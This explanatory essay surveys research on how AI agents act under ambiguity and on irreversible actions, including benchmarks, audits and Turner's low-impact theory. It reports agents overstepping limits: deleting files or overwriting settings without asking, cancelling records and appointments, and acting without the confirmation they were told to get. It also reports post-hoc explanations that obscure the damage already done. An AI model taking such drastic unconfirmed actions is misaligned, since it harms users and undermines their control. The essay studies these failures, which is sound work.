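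Agents fail in different ways depending on which part of a task is unclear. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, leaving the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models in four software frameworks, for 20,160 runs in total. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

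As when the designer forgets to mention the vase, the agent finishes the job and the damage doesn't show in the measure of success. The test grades agents on rules they were never told, as the hidden scores in *AI Safety Gridworlds* do. To estimate how much the agents' questions could have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with runs of the same agent on the complete task. This recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the broken constraints. Presumably an agent doesn't ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. The theory's remedy is for the agent to keep options open even where it has no particular doubt.

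*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. One test told it to delete "the large files that are causing lag" from a folder that could also contain large and important archives. In every case with an unclear request, the agent guessed what the user meant and took drastic action, such as deleting files or overwriting settings, without asking. It behaved safely in 58.9% of all 34 cases. Those cases cover six kinds of risk, so the complete failure on unclear requests comes from only a handful of examples, all using the same underlying model.

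### Saying and doing

An agent can express uncertainty in words and still act as if it had none, and a test that covers only its final message can miss this. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks both the message and the log of actions. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back from the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or conflicting evidence. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

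The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. Skill at carrying out tasks was largely unrelated to skill at holding back. Liu and colleagues also describe a failure they call post-hoc abstention. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one cancels first, finds no suitable seat, and then gives a careful-sounding explanation of why it can't complete the request, even though the traveller now has no flight. About half of the pairs involve only reading and reporting, so the overall score only partly measures how agents treat irreversible actions.

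*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) measured this pattern in one model. In one test, the agent could irreversibly cancel a record even though another record also matched the request. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B cancelled a record, its final message, sent after the cancellation, mentioned the other match.

In the theory, uncertainty affects behaviour by changing which action has the highest expected value. A warning given after the agent has acted does not affect its choice, though the user may still appreciate it. Asking every time doesn't reflect uncertainty either, because the agent asks whether or not the request is clear. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting alone tends to make agents either ask every time or ask questions too vague to be useful.

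Agents that remember past conversations can also learn the wrong lesson from them. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user deletes a minor scheduled job and tells the agent not to bother confirming. The agent saves a note that it should not ask before any destructive or irreversible action. Later it has to cancel what looks like a duplicate appointment. Without the note, the agent checked the records, found that the two appointments belonged to different people, and made the harmful cancellation in none of ten runs. With the note, it cancelled without checking in all ten, and a member of the user's family lost the last slot before a deadline. The agent updated its belief about the user from her behaviour, as an assistance game requires, but it treated a remark about one trivial job as evidence about every irreversible action.

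The agent might have avoided this if it had kept a link to the original conversation and reread it before cancelling. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) treats such a link as an option in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Let $c_0$ be the cost of keeping the link and $c$ the cost of using it later. Let $r_0$ be the agent's expected loss if it acts without looking, and $r_Z$ its expected loss if it looks first. Keeping the link is then worth

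$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_0 - r_Z - c,\; 0)\big] - c_0.$$

Suppose one request in ten is risky, looking first saves 30 in those cases and nothing in the others, and the costs are $c = 5$ and $c_0 = 1$. The link is then worth $0.1 \times 25 - 1 = 1.5$, even though the agent uses it for only one request in ten.

### Whether agents notice that they are losing options

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) directly tests whether language models protect their future options. A free observation usually can't hurt someone who is deciding alone, but it can in the 60 small story worlds Zhang built. The agent may read some records and then travel back in time once to change something. In one version of the rules, reading only informs the agent, while in the other, whatever the agent has read stays true and can no longer be changed.

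In one story, a dance troupe must gather at the right gate with a dragon's head, which it forgets 70% of the time. The agent can go back and load the head. A notice names the gate, and a photo shows whether the head was left behind. The best policy, which guarantees success, is to read the notice and load the head without looking at the photo. If the agent looks at the photo and sees the head still in the hall, it can no longer load the head, so looking first reduces the chance of success to 30%.

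Half of the worlds contain a trap of this kind. Each model played each of them 12 times, and a program calculated the best possible policy exactly. That policy succeeded in 91% of these episodes.

| Model | Read the trap | Succeeded | Read the trap when notes said what each record locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 12% |
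| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 81% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, these agents understood the rule. They played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences. After reading a trap, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted the change they had just made impossible, and when Sonnet did, it nearly always said that the change would fail. In a story about calligraphy scrolls, Haiku correctly worked out that it had a 60% chance of success if it acted at once, and that looking at a photo might make success impossible. It then looked at the photo, which halved its chances. It had all the information it needed, but it never compared acting at once with looking first.

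Placing a general reminder under every record, without saying what that record would lock, reduced trap reading to between 1% and 6% for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. Giving the same reminder once reduced it by only a third to a half. These models can evidently work out which options an action removes, but they don't reliably do so unprompted. The consequence of looking is clearer under the time-travel rule than in most real situations, so models could do worse in practice. But the rule is so unusual that models may have had little chance to learn the right habit. A language model drafted and checked the stories, and no human has yet validated them independently.

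### From a formula to a trained agent

A well-timed reminder works around the problem, but a designer would prefer an agent that weighs its options without one. Turner and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't provide a way to train such an agent. Turner argues that reward in training reinforces whatever computation led to it, so an agent trained on the reward function $R'$ need not adopt $R'$ as a goal. An agent rewarded for going round vases might learn to value its options, or it might learn a habit of going round vases. Turner and colleagues therefore think that work on low-impact AI has to begin with a better understanding of how AI systems generalise from their training.

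In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested small models in a simulated office where each tool had a hidden label indicating whether its effects could be undone. They told the models to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, but in a single set of tests Qwen3-4B deleted things or sent messages without confirmation 94 times. Fine-tuning on good examples raised its task success in the office from 53% to 99% and taught it to ask for confirmation there. In an online shop with new tools, it was still better at completing tasks than before fine-tuning, but it lost much of the habit of asking. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that it had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. Showing it the labels helped only a little.

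Li and colleagues try to train a model directly on the value of information. Their method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as estimated by a separate copy of the model. Another part of the reward teaches the model when to ask. *AssistanceZero* proposes a more ambitious method, training a language model in an assistance game played through conversation with a simulated user whose task is hidden. The assistant would gain by asking good questions because it would start out unsure of the task. This proposal is still a sketch, and neither method rewards an agent for keeping options open.

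Even if a method works, people might not use it as its inventors intend. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner imagined a knob that limits how much impact an AI system may have. If a higher setting makes the system more useful, companies will feel pressure to set it slightly higher than their competitors do. Many companies would decide independently, so the least cautious could do great harm even if the others were careful. Turner expected companies to set the knob too high. Turner also considered it more urgent to learn how to train a system to reliably pursue any chosen goal than to choose the goal well.

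The experiments give some reason to take the worry about competition seriously, because a customer who compared the agents in *AM-Bench* by how many tasks they finished would hardly have noticed how often they broke unclear constraints.
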